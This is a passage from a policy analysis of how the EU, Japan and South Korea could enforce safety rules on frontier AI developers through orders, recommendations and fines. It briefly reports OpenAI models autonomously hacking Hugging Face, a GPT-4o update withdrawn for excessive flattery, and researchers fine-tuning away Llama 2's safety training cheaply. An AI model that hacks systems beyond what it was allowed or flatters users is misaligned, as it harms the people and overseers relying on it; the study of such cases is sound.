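It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a company directly for breaking a commitment. The Digital Services Act lists this as grounds for a fine, but the AI Act mentions commitments only as a factor in setting the amount. The Commission might argue that a binding commitment is a measure requested under Article 93, but that argument is a little strained because the company offered the commitment. Otherwise, the Commission would have to make a formal request and wait for the company to disobey it before imposing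 a fine. The Commission would be wise to include an expiry date and a schedule of tests in every commitment it accepts.

### The firmer procedure for AI systems

Article 79 gives national authorities a firmer procedure for risky AI systems. An authority with good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority requires the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days.

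If the company does nothing, the authority must provisionally ban or restrict the system on its national market. It informs the Commission and the other member states, and the measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months.

Once an authority finds that a recruitment program unlawfully rejects women, the law therefore allows about three weeks for corrective action, but it sets no deadline for correcting a model that helps criminals break into hospitals. The lack of a deadline is partly excusable, since withdrawing a large model could disable thousands of products overnight, and a fixed deadline might force the Commission to act before it understood the consequences. Still, the law could have set a deadline for the milder measures.

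One advantage of Article 93 is that a single request covers the whole EU, while an order under Article 79 begins in one country. Another is that the Commission can act on a systemic risk even when the provider has broken no rule. National authorities can act without a breach only on high-risk systems, under Article 82.

The AI Office might also be able to use Article 79, through its market surveillance powers over systems such as ChatGPT. But it would have to find a breach of the rules for AI systems, and fewer of those rules apply to a general chatbot than to a recruitment program.

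### Japan's recommendation, then order, then penalty

The Japanese working group's secretariat sketched recommendations and orders on 11 November, and both later versions of the outline include them. IT之家 reports that under the 27 November version, the government would issue a recommendation if it judged a company's measures inadequate, an order if the company ignored the recommendation, and a penalty if it still refused.

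The 18 November draft is inconsistent about when the penalty applies. 日本時事新聞 reports that the draft's list of legal provisions includes penalties for breaching an order, while its discussion of principles favours penalising companies that do not follow a recommendation. If the bill penalised both, a recommendation would differ little from an order. Tuoi Tre News's account of the later version mentions punishment only for disobeying orders, so the bill is more likely to penalise only breaches of orders.

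No account makes clear whether an order could force a company to withdraw a model. The 18 November draft refers to orders about safety measures, a phrase that clearly covers strengthening a filter but might not cover closing a service. Parliament should state explicitly whether orders can go that far, because a court may hesitate to read a power to close a business into a phrase about safety measures.

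Faisal adds that the government could publicly name companies that fail to comply with recommendations or orders, though neither of the two news agency accounts mentions this. Naming would give a recommendation some force before any penalty applied, because investors and large customers such as banks would ask questions. It would have less effect on a developer that has few Japanese customers or already has a bad reputation. If the government announced that a company had left a dangerous vulnerability open, criminals would also learn which model to try. Officials could name the company at once and keep the technical details secret until it had fixed the fault.

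### Why Japan prefers to start gently

The gradual approach fits the government's view of when to regulate. In December 2024, the expert panel behind the 2025 law wanted legal regulation only where companies could not be expected to act voluntarily, Jiji Press reported. Recommendations help the government find out which companies those are. Most companies will presumably comply, and the government can save its orders for the rest.

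A recommendation also makes a vague duty precise. A statute can't list the right safeguards for models that don't exist yet, so the bill will probably require something like "necessary measures". It would be unfair to punish a company for misjudging what that meant. A recommendation can specify a type of request to block and a deadline for doing so, which leaves the company little room to claim that it misunderstood the duty.

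Another reason for using these steps is that Japanese companies and officials already know how to work with them from the personal information protection law. At the working group's first meeting, Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, said a simple choice between stricter and looser regulation was inadequate, according to 日本時事新聞. A system that is lenient with companies that cooperate and strict with those that refuse would fit that view.

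Moving from a recommendation to an order and then a criminal complaint can take months when the recipient ignores each step. In 2022, an anonymous website published a map of people in Japan who had gone bankrupt, with their names and addresses. Japan's personal information regulator recommended in July that the operator stop, issued an order in November, and filed a criminal complaint in January 2023, about six months after the recommendation. The case is an imperfect guide to large AI companies, because the operator was hard to trace and they would not be.

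### Emergency orders

日本時事新聞 reports that participants at the working group's 28 October meeting raised the possibility of emergency orders where public safety was at stake. The idea does not appear in the secretariat's November sketch or among the five matters that the 18 November draft would put into law, and the reports on the 27 November outline do not mention it.

Japanese law already has good precedents for urgent orders. The personal information regulator can issue an order without first making a recommendation if a violation seriously harms people's rights and the matter is urgent. Product safety law also allows emergency orders. The economy ministry used one in November 2005 to make Matsushita, now Panasonic, recall kerosene heaters after carbon monoxide from them had killed people.

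Officials with an emergency power might close a useful service because of an alarming news story, and the company could lose customers permanently even if the story proved false. The bill could limit the power to imminent danger to life or essential services, make each order expire after two weeks unless renewed, and require a hearing soon afterwards. With those limits, the case for including the power is strong, because the working group's own reason for legislating is the prospect of harm on an unprecedented scale.

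Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a much blunter power proposed in the United States. A bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited a case in which OpenAI's models autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without OpenAI's intent. Capability is a very low bar for a shutdown, because a model can be capable of great harm and still be safe to offer if its safeguards hold.

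### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest existing parallel to the Japanese proposal. Its safety duties apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations and meet further conditions. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and must have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

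If an investigation finds a violation, the science ministry can order the company to stop or correct it. Unlike the Japanese outline, the law does not require the ministry to issue a recommendation first. Under both, a company that breaches the safety duty pays a penalty only if it disobeys the order.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A developer that earned $10 million a day from a model would make that much in about three minutes. Such a company would obey the order only to protect its reputation and stay on good terms with the government.

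The ministry announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of human rights. A company that disobeys an order in 2026 can therefore expect no fine. The grace period gives small firms time to learn the rules, but the few companies able to train a model with 10^26 operations have large legal departments and did not need it.

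The order also requires a violation. If a developer has assessed and managed its risks as the law requires, but its model is still dangerous, the ministry may have no grounds to issue one. The Commission could request risk-reduction measures in the same situation.

Members of the National Assembly have noticed some of these weaknesses. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. A bill from Kim Sung-won and colleagues would let the state designate and manage high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety. Another from Kim Hyun and colleagues would make companies set the limits of an AI agent's permissions in advance and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems, which is directly relevant to break-ins like those of 2026. All nine bills were still at an early stage in August, and as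 안 describes them, none would raise the fine for disobeying an order.

### The theory of escalating enforcement

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made the best-known case for regulators to start gently. They described enforcement as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings and fines, and the loss of a company's licence at the top. The regulator moves up when a company refuses to cooperate and back down when it complies.

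The reasoning is that companies break rules for different reasons, and a regulator can't tell at first which kind it faces. Some make honest mistakes, and heavy punishment makes them defensive and leads them to hide their problems. Others break the rules because it is profitable, and trying to persuade them wastes time. If the regulator always starts with persuasion and escalates after a refusal, the honest companies comply early and the calculating ones learn that refusing is worse for them than complying. Most cases can then end at the persuasion stage because companies know the regulator can escalate to the harshest sanctions.

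An enforcement pyramid works only if developers fear its most severe sanction. South Korea's is a $20,000 penalty, which is hardly frightening. The EU can request withdrawal of the model, which would alarm any developer. Whether Japan's pyramid would work depends on details that the bill has yet to settle, especially whether an order can shut down a service.

The main criticism, which Robert Baldwin and Julia Black made in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), is that gradual escalation may be wrong for potentially catastrophic risks, where the regulator may need to go straight to severe measures. Braithwaite would not necessarily disagree, because he treats starting with the mildest measures as a presumption that officials can set aside. Otherwise, the theory fits frontier AI fairly well, because regulators deal with the same few companies repeatedly. It supports using Japan's sequence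 for ordinary faults and an emergency order for rare, urgent ones.

### Possible remedies and how to check them

The fastest remedy is usually to make a model refuse more requests. A developer can make a classifier stricter within hours, but it will then also block more legitimate work, such as questions from a hospital's engineers about how an attack on their own network might proceed. Verifying users reduces this problem, because security firms can prove who they are and keep full access while anonymous accounts get a more cautious service. Faisal reports that the Japanese rules would require providers of AI with offensive cyber capabilities to verify users and refuse requests that amount to cyberattacks. Criminals can buy or steal verified accounts, so the developer would still need to monitor how people use them.

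A developer can also limit access to a model's dangerous functions. It might stop the model from running code, cap the number of requests per account, or offer the model's strongest hacking abilities only to vetted customers. Retraining changes the model itself but takes weeks or longer. It often trains the model to refuse requests without removing the underlying knowledge, so a persistent attacker may still get past the refusals.

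Withdrawal is technically easy for a hosted model. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI had an earlier version ready, which made the decision much easier. Withdrawing a model with no good replacement would disrupt the businesses that rely on it, including security firms that use it to find flaws before criminals do.

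Officials should generally order a result and leave the method to the company. An order to "block requests for working attack code" is better than one to "change this setting", because the company's engineers know more about the setting and the official's choice may be out of date within a month. The order then needs a test of compliance that both sides understand.

That test must be large. Suppose officials send 300 new attack requests to a repaired model and it refuses them all. A model that fails 1% of the time would still pass with probability

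0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

so the result rules out a failure rate much above 1%, at the usual 95% level of confidence, and no more. If criminals sent 10,000 similar requests a month, about 100 could succeed. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the officials would need about 3,000 requests without a failure.

They would also have to repeat the test, because developers change their models and filters constantly. In 2009, Microsoft made a binding commitment to show European Windows users a choice of web browsers. A software update dropped the choice screen, and over 14 months about 15 million users did not see it. The Commission, which had relied largely on Microsoft's own reports, fined the company €561 million in 2013. An AI developer could break a commitment by accident just as easily. In Japan, AISI would presumably run the repeat tests.

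### An example: a model that helps criminals attack hospitals

Suppose it is March 2028 and Japan has passed a law that follows the outline. On 6 March, a security firm tells officials in Brussels and Tokyo that criminals are using a hosted model to break into hospitals. The model finds flaws in old scheduling software and writes working attack code, which the criminals could not have done alone. The developer replies that a search engine would have helped them just as much, and declines to change anything.

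| Date | EU | Japan, if the outline became law |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | AI Office consults the AI Board | Government demands a report within a week |
| 10 March | Commission requests access to the model | Developer prepares its report |
| 14 March | Experts test the model | Report arrives; AISI begins its assessment |
| 24 March | Tests confirm the danger | AISI finds the safeguards inadequate |
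| 27 March | Commission sends the developer its proposed measures for comment | Government recommends stronger safeguards within two weeks |
| 11 April | Commission formally requests the measures, due in a week | Government announces a planned order and allows two weeks for an explanation |
| 18 April | Deadline for the measures | Developer prepares its explanation |
| 25 April | Commission can move towards a fine | Government issues the order, due in a week |
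| 2 May | | Deadline for the order; a penalty can follow |

Most of these intervals are guesses, since neither Article 93 nor the Japanese outline sets them. The exception is the time companies have to comment on the Commission's proposed measures, which is at least ten working days under a rule the AI Act takes from general product law.

The EU deadline falls 43 days after the tip, and the Japanese deadline falls 57 days after it. If the criminals broke into one hospital every three days, they would reach about 14 hospitals by the EU deadline and 19 by the Japanese one. Much of the delay comes from giving the company a fair hearing, which is worthwhile when the facts are in doubt, but the delay does great harm when the facts are already clear.

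Both governments could move much faster. The product law lets authorities act first and hear the company afterwards if the matter is urgent. The Commission does not need to evaluate a model before requesting that it be restricted, so it could make that request on 8 March. Because it would be acting on one security firm's evidence, a narrow measure, such as suspending the model's coding tools for unverified accounts for two weeks, would be easier to defend.

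The outline of Japan's proposed rules, as reported, sets no minimum time between a recommendation and an order. The government could issue a recommendation on 8 March with a 24-hour deadline and an order on 10 March, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets officials skip hearing the company's explanation when the public interest urgently requires it. If officials are willing to act this quickly, the lack of a power to issue an emergency order might delay them by only two days.

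Officials are sometimes cautious, however, and a clever company would stall rather than refuse outright. It would promise a new filter by Friday, deliver half of it and ask for another week. The government would then have to decide whether the company had ignored the recommendation. With an emergency power, the government could act during an attack on hospitals without first settling that question.

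### Models that anyone can download

Neither government could stop the attacks this way if the developer had published the model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model offline. The developer can't switch off other people's copies or force them to install a safer version, and it usually doesn't know who has a copy.

In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but this did not affect copies people had already downloaded. Users also alter and compress models, so a search for files with the original's digital fingerprint would miss many copies.

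Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can train away its safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from a large version of Llama 2 with one graphics processor and less than $200. If a developer responded to a corrective order by publishing a model that refuses more requests, criminals would keep using the old one or retrain the new one.

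An order could still make the developer stop distributing the weights. Under the EU Act, this applies even if the weights are free, because the definition of making a model available, which Springlex reproduces, includes free supply in the course of a commercial activity. But Article 93 applies only to the model's provider, so the Commission could not use it to make an unrelated website delete its copy. National authorities could act against AI systems that other companies had built on the model, if those systems broke the rules. These steps would keep the model from casual users but do little to stop a determined gang, so warning the hospitals and repairing their software would probably help more.

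Physical recalls are rarely complete. Matsushita sent notices to every household in Japan and was still looking for its heaters years later. Recalling an AI model would be harder because, unlike a heater, it can be copied.

Regulators therefore need to act before a model's weights are published. A developer could offer a new model through its own servers for several months, fix what goes wrong, and release the weights only if no serious danger appears. The EU's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk already apply before release, so the Commission has some basis for insisting on a staged release like this. Japan's outline concentrates on services, and Google has asked the government to avoid duties that apply before release. If the government agreed, any order concerning an open-weight model would come too late.

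## Fines and criminal penalties

The European Commission can fine a frontier developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a safety rule or obstructing officials. Japan's outline would penalise only companies that defy the government. Only one report gives an amount. It says the maximum fine would be 100 million yen, which is small relative to a large developer's revenue, and that individuals could face up to a year in prison. Neither the 18 November draft nor the news agency reports on the later outline confirm these penalties. The bill has not gone to parliament.

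### What the Commission can fine

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model that has intentionally or negligently:

- breached the Act's rules for such providers;
- failed to answer a demand for documents or information, or answered it falsely, incompletely or misleadingly;
- failed to carry out a corrective measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

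A fine for breaching the rules is a direct penalty because it punishes the breach itself. Penalties on the other grounds are indirect because they punish a company for disobeying or misleading the authority.

The AI Act sets the same maximum fine for all four grounds, which is unusual in EU law. Under the Digital Services Act, the cap is 6% of turnover for breaching the main duties but only 1% for giving a false answer, so a company may find it cheaper to lie than to hand over proof of a serious breach. The AI Act's single maximum largely removes that incentive.

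A company might commit two of these breaches, for instance by running a model without a working filter for questions about biological weapons and then sending the Commission invented test results. Article 101 does not make clear whether the cap would apply to each breach or to the total.

The Commission does not have to prove that anyone meant to break the law. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement. The authority does not have to identify the employee responsible or show that management knew. The same test would probably apply under Article 101. A developer that never tested its model against a well-known method of getting round safeguards would then be negligent, but one whose safeguards failed against a previously unknown method might not be.

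Fines became possible a year after the duties began. If a company had no copyright policy from January to December 2026, the Commission can fine it for August onwards. It probably can't count the earlier months towards the fine, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed.

### How the Commission sets the amount

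When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company made under Article 93 or the Code of Practice. The fine must also be proportionate. A late summary of training data should lead to a far smaller fine than a missing safeguard against cyberattacks, but nobody can calculate either fine in advance because Article 101 contains no formula for combining these factors.

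Following the Code can lower a fine, though the Act does not guarantee a specific reduction. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat commitments under the Code as a possible mitigating factor. Keeping those commitments matters more than signing the Code, because a company that has met them all has good evidence that it was not negligent and may avoid a fine altogether. A company that signed the Code and then ignored it would struggle to argue that it didn't know what to do.

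Article 101 does not mention self-reporting as a factor in the Commission's fines. Article 99, which covers fines by national authorities, requires them to consider self-reporting, cooperation and efforts to limit the harm. The Commission could still reward a company for coming forward, because proportionality allows it, but a developer deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident can't rely on that. In cartel cases, the first company to confess can escape a fine entirely. The Commission should publish a similar, if less generous, policy for AI incidents.

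The maximum fine F depends on the company's annual worldwide turnover T:

F = max(€15 million, 0.03 × T)

The two amounts are equal when turnover is €500 million. The cap is €15 million for any company below that, and it rises with turnover above it.

The maximum fine depends on turnover in the "preceding financial year", which in competition law means the year before the decision. If the same reading applies here, the timing of a decision would matter greatly for companies growing as fast as AI developers. For example, if a developer's turnover rose from €4 billion in 2026 to €20 billion in 2027, the maximum fine for the same breach would be €120 million in a 2027 decision and €600 million in a 2028 decision.

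The AI Act is less clear about whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group. EU competition law counts the whole group's sales because it fines "undertakings", a term that covers a parent and its subsidiaries together. Article 101 of the AI Act refers to the turnover of "providers". A group that put its AI business in a subsidiary with few sales could therefore argue for a much lower cap. The Commission would reply that the article requires fines to be dissuasive and that such a fine would not be, but the legislators could have prevented the argument by writing "undertakings".

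### The separate fines in Article 99

Article 99 of the AI Act sets the fine of up to 7% of turnover that news reports often give as the Act's maximum. The article covers AI systems and other matters that national authorities supervise.

| Breach | Maximum fine under Article 99 |
|---|---|
| Using AI for a banned practice, such as social scoring | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| Breaching most other duties on AI systems | €15 million or 3% |
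| Giving authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% |

Article 99 caps fines for most companies at a fixed amount or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower amount applies. Article 101 has no such exception for smaller companies. A company with €10 million in turnover would face a cap of €300,000 under Article 99 for a faulty recruitment program, and €15 million under Article 101 for a faulty general-purpose model. Proportionality should keep the actual fine under Article 101 well below €15 million.

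A frontier developer that sells a product built on its own model can be fined under Article 101 for the model and under Article 99 for the product.

### The amounts reported for Japan

Faisal reports that companies could be fined up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for disobeying an order and that individuals could face up to a year in prison, but he names no source for these figures. 日本時事新聞 notes that the 18 November draft specified neither the type of penalty nor the maximum. Tuoi Tre News and IT之家, relaying reports from the Jiji and Kyodo agencies, say the 27 November outline includes penalties but give no amounts. Officials had given the working group a table showing the EU and California caps for comparison.

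Both numbers in Faisal's report are plausible because they match Japan's personal information protection law. Since December 2020, a company that disobeys an order from the personal information regulator has faced a fine of up to 100 million yen, and the individual responsible has faced up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 1 million yen. Japanese drafters usually keep penalties in line with those for similar offences, so they would look to this law. The bill submitted to parliament could still contain different numbers.

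The drafters should not copy the rest of that law's scale. Its maximum fine is 500,000 yen for refusing to answer the regulator but 100 million yen for a company that disobeys an order, so a developer could withhold the evidence needed to justify an order and risk only the smaller fine. The bill should set the same maximum for both offences, as Article 101 does.

Japanese laws of this kind normally punish both the person who committed the offence and their employer. If an AI company's head of products decided to ignore an order, for example, prosecutors could charge both that person and the company. Since a 1965 Supreme Court ruling, courts have presumed that the company was also at fault unless it proves that it took proper care in choosing and supervising the employee. Judges can suspend a one-year sentence, and probably would for a first offence, but the manager would still have a criminal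 record.

### Criminal fines and administrative surcharges

The penalties in Faisal's account are criminal because they include a prison term. The European Commission imposes its fines itself, without a criminal trial. In Japan, officials would refer the case to prosecutors, who would decide whether to charge the company, and a court would set the fine.

Japan traditionally backs administrative orders with criminal penalties. A ministry issues an order under a particular law, and the same law makes disobeying it an offence. Such provisions are easy to draft and give the accused the full protection of a criminal trial, but prosecutors must be willing to pursue a technical case that they may find hard to prove.

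Japan's main alternative to criminal fines is the administrative surcharge, a payment that an agency orders without going to court. Parliament introduced surcharges in 1977 to take away the profits of cartels. They usually follow a formula based on sales, so they grow with the business. The agency does not need to prove criminal intent. The Supreme Court ruled in 1998 that imposing both a surcharge and a criminal fine on a company for the same cartel does not violate the constitution's ban on double punishment.

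A Japanese law on smartphone software, aimed at Apple and Google, took full effect in December 2025 and sets surcharges at 20% of the relevant sales in Japan. At that rate, an AI developer with 50 billion yen a year in Japanese sales would owe about 830 million yen for disobeying an order for one month, more than eight times Faisal's maximum.

Japan's parliament has recently extended surcharges to personal data violations. In January, MLex's *Japan to amend data privacy law to facilitate AI training* (2026) described the planned fines as proportionate to profit. In April, Jiji Press' *Japan to Fine Repeat Personal Info Rule Violators* (2026) reported that the government had introduced a bill to fine businesses for repeated serious violations. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026), the upper house passed the bill on 10 July, and the law also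 relaxed the rules on using personal data to develop AI. PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026) notes that the amended law also covers companies abroad that handle the data of people in Japan when selling to them.

Four months later, the working group did not propose a similar surcharge for AI. When a company sells customer records illegally, its profit is the price it received, but when a developer skips a safety test, its profit is the money and time it saved, which officials would struggle to measure. The law could mostly avoid this difficulty for disobeyed orders by basing the surcharge on sales during the period of disobedience. Parliament could add such a surcharge to the bill and keep criminal penalties for lies and deliberate defiance.

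### Direct and indirect penalties

The 18 November draft accepts that the government needs penalties to back its demands for information. It prefers "indirect" penalties for ignoring official demands and recommendations, and rejects "direct" ones for what companies do or fail to do when they develop or use AI. 日本時事新聞 explains that a company would be punished only for failing to respond to the state, not immediately for neglecting its safety measures.

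This follows from the group's view that Japan should not regulate AI development or use as such. It also fits the draft's promise of clear and predictable rules, because a company can easily tell whether it has received an order.

Japan's constitution also requires criminal rules to be clear. In a 1975 case about a demonstration in the city of Tokushima, the Supreme Court held that a person of ordinary judgment must be able to tell whether a criminal rule covers a given act. A statute that made it a crime to lack "necessary" AI safeguards might fail that test, whereas an order to block a particular type of request within two weeks would easily pass.

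The main weakness of indirect penalties is that a company is not penalized for its first fault. It can release a model with poor safeguards and fix them only if officials complain. If officials never notice, the company saves the cost of better safeguards. If the model helps someone attack a power grid before officials notice, the company still faces no penalty under the AI law, because it has not disobeyed an order. Indirect penalties work best when the authority can step in before serious harm occurs, which is hard to guarantee with systems that can cause such harm in a day.

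Other laws partly fill this gap. Japan's Penal Code punishes individuals who cause death or injury through professional negligence with up to five years in prison. But the offence does not cover companies, and convictions are hard to obtain when a disaster has many causes. Courts acquitted the former executives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company who stood trial over the Fukushima nuclear accident, and the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals in 2025. Victims could also sue an AI developer for damages if they could show that the model caused their loss.

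Direct penalties also have drawbacks. Companies may hide faults that they would otherwise discuss, and cautious ones may withhold useful products because they can't tell what the law requires. The EU accepts these risks to give developers a reason to be careful from the start. Its Code of Practice reduces the uncertainty by explaining in detail what compliance involves.

At its October meeting, the Japanese working group raised the possibility of direct penalties where public safety was at stake, 日本時事新聞 reports. The group could still adopt a narrow version. For example, the bill could make it an offence to release a model after the company's own tests had shown that it gives practical help with biological weapons, unless the company had added and tested a safeguard. Engineers would understand this rule, and honest mistakes would not break it. Enforcement could still begin with a recommendation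 for faults that are matters of judgment.

### Whether a missed incident report would be an offence

The 18 November draft gives conflicting indications of whether a company would commit an offence as soon as it failed to report a serious incident, or only after it ignored an official demand. In their accounts of the 27 November outline, Tuoi Tre News and IT之家 describe penalties for disobeying orders, and Faisal adds penalties for false reports, but none of them makes clear what would happen to a company that sent no report.

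Existing Japanese laws differ on whether failing to report an incident is itself an offence. An employer that fails to report a worker's death or injury to the labour authorities commits an offence and can be fined up to 500,000 yen. A manufacturer that fails to report a serious accident involving a consumer product first receives an order to improve its internal procedures, and commits an offence only if it disobeys. The personal information law handles data leaks the same way, but with a recommendation before the order.

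The emphasis on indirect penalties makes the gentler approach slightly more likely, but it would be the wrong choice for deliberate concealment. Under that approach, a developer could learn that its model helped criminals shut down a hospital and keep quiet. If a journalist revealed this a year later and officials demanded a report, the developer could submit one by the new deadline and avoid a fine. An immediate penalty for knowingly hiding grave harm would be compatible with the group's reasons for avoiding direct penalties, because it would not punish weak safeguards or experiments. A company that merely reported late could receive a warning.

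### What the caps mean for different companies

At Faisal's exchange rate, 100 million yen is roughly half a million euros. The table compares that amount with the EU cap for a small firm, a large developer and Alphabet, Google's parent company, which reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025.

| Company | Annual turnover | EU cap | 100 million yen as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
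| Small firm | €10 million | €15 million, or 150% of turnover | About 5% |
| Large developer | €20 billion | €600 million, or 3% | About 0.0025% |
| Alphabet | $403 billion | About $12.1 billion, or 3% | About 0.00016% |

The large developer makes 100 million yen in sales in about 13 minutes, Alphabet in less than one minute, and the small firm in more than two weeks. A fixed maximum fine is therefore most severe for small companies, which are the least likely to have a frontier model.

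The EU's percentage cap is based on turnover, which is a poor measure of what an AI company can afford. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product to sell. If a company in that position released a dangerous model, its fine would be capped at €15 million, less than 1% of the money it had raised.

### Whether the penalties deter

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated breaking the law as a calculation. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if

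p × F > G,

where p is the probability of the penalty, F its size, and G the company's gain from breaking the rule.

Suppose the developer with €20 billion in turnover can gain €50 million by releasing a model a month before its safety tests finish. If it expects the maximum EU fine of €600 million, the fine deters it when the chance of paying is above 50/600, or about 8%. But authorities seldom impose the maximum. If the developer expects a tenth of that, €60 million, the chance of paying must be above 83% to deter it. The AI Office's ability to detect breaches therefore matters as much as the size of the cap.

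Under the Japanese outline, the probability of a penalty, p, is zero for the same decision, because the government can penalize a company only after the company disobeys it. Once the company receives an order, officials know about the fault and will check whether the company has fixed it. At that point p may be close to 1, so a fine only has to exceed the gain from disobeying to deter the company.

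Whether a fine is enough to make a company comply depends on the order. If the order requires a better filter that costs 30 million yen, a fine of 100 million yen is enough. If it requires the company to suspend a service with 50 billion yen in annual sales, complying loses the company about 137 million yen in revenue a day. Some of that revenue goes on running costs, but by this calculation alone, the company would still do better to pay the fine.

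Repeated fines would help, and the government could issue a new order each time. The EU also has a gap. Many EU laws let the Commission impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until the company complies. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions such payments when it describes how to set the amount, but never gives the Commission the power to impose them. The mention looks like a remnant of an earlier draft. If a company still refused to comply after being fined, the Commission would have to fine it again.

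Becker's formula leaves out most of what a large company would worry about. Banks and hospitals might stop using a model whose developer had defied a safety order, and Japanese public bodies often bar companies from bidding for contracts after serious misconduct. A conviction could cost far more than the fine. This risk is smaller for a company whose customers can't easily switch to another model, or don't know which model their software uses.

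Personal liability changes managers' incentives. Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, while the manager who ignored the order may already have received a bonus for meeting the launch date. Even a small risk of prison could outweigh that bonus. The Japanese proposal is tougher on this point than the AI Act, which does not provide for prison. However, the bill should specify who is responsible for carrying out an order, because a company might otherwise leave the decision to a junior employee in Tokyo.

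Losing access to a market may worry a developer more than any fine. The Commission can request a model's withdrawal, and a company that earns €4 billion a year in Europe would lose about €1 billion in three months without sales. Developers in Japan would face the same risk only if orders there can close a service.

It is also easier to deter a company that compares the penalty with its own gain than to make it pay for the harm it risks. If a model could cause €10 billion in damage and the chance of a penalty were 20%, a fine would have to be €50 billion to reflect the full expected harm. Both caps are far below that for the developer in this example, and most companies couldn't pay such a fine anyway. For the worst dangers, governments have to rely mainly on stopping the release or getting the model fixed in time.

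### Defending against an EU fine

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. The findings should describe the alleged breach and the evidence clearly enough for the developer to answer them. The developer might argue, for example, that the testers used an old version of the model or that it had already fixed the fault.

The EU Charter also gives the company a right to see its file, subject to other people's legitimate secrets. In an AI case, the developer may need to see the test questions to check whether the test was fair, but it could then train the model on them. The Commission could disclose the questions and write new ones, or let only the company's outside lawyers and experts read them. EU competition procedures already use similar restrictions for business secrets.

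Article 101 requires the Commission to set out the procedure for fines in more detail, and it did so in the 2026 implementing regulation that also governs model evaluations. The rules took effect eight days after the power to fine, so the delay is unlikely to affect any case.

The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's General Court within two months and ten days, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can only uphold or annul most Commission decisions, but Article 101 gives them unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can also change the amount. They rarely raise it, but in 2007 the court added €54,000 to a cartel fine of about €35 million on the chemical company BASF.

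Court review can take more than a decade. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its position in the computer chip market. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024. An AI model would be obsolete long before such a case ended. A legal challenge does not automatically suspend the decision, but the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee in place of payment until the judgment.

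A company may also object to being fined twice for the same facts. If a model leaked personal data because of a weak safeguard, both the Commission and a data protection authority could fine the developer. In *bpost* (2022), the Court of Justice allowed two sets of proceedings if the law makes them foreseeable, the authorities coordinate, and the total penalty is proportionate to the offence.

### Defending against a Japanese order and prosecution

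Under Japan's proposed sequence, a developer would have several chances to object before it paid a penalty. It could decline a recommendation, which is not binding, although this would make an order more likely. Before issuing the order, the government would normally have to let the company explain itself. For most orders of this kind, the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a chance to explain in writing, while withdrawing a licence requires a fuller hearing.

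The company could then ask a court to cancel the order, normally within six months of learning of it. As in the EU, suing does not suspend the order, but the court can suspend it to prevent serious damage. A developer told to close its service would have a good argument for suspension, though the judges would have to weigh its lost sales against the danger to the public.

If prosecutors charged the company, they would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt. Japan's quick written procedure for minor crimes covers fines only up to 1 million yen, so a fine near the reported maximum would require a full trial. The defence could also challenge the order itself. In 1978, the Supreme Court acquitted a bathhouse company charged with operating too close to a children's park, because the prefecture had approved the park to stop the bathhouse from opening.

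Prosecutors would normally have to prove intent as well, because Japan's Penal Code punishes negligence only where a law provides for it. A developer that ignored an order would clearly be guilty, but one that installed a filter that blocked only half of the dangerous requests could argue that it had tried to comply. In the EU, the Commission could fine the same company for negligence. The Japanese government could avoid much of this difficulty by setting a measurable target in each order, such as a maximum failure rate on a new set of test questions, and requiring the company to report its score by the deadline. A company that knew it had missed the target and kept the service running unchanged would struggle to argue that it had made an honest mistake.

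## Enforcement against developers based abroad

Most frontier developers are based in the United States or China, so the European Commission and the Japanese government would often be enforcing their rules against foreign companies. The EU AI Act covers foreign developers, and the Japanese outline would too, although the bill has not gone to parliament. Whether officials can enforce the rules depends mainly on how much a developer would lose by leaving the market. Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with little business in Europe, has ignored tens of millions of euros in fines there. OpenAI, by contrast, changed ChatGPT within a month so that it could offer the service in Italy again.

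### Applying a law abroad and enforcing it

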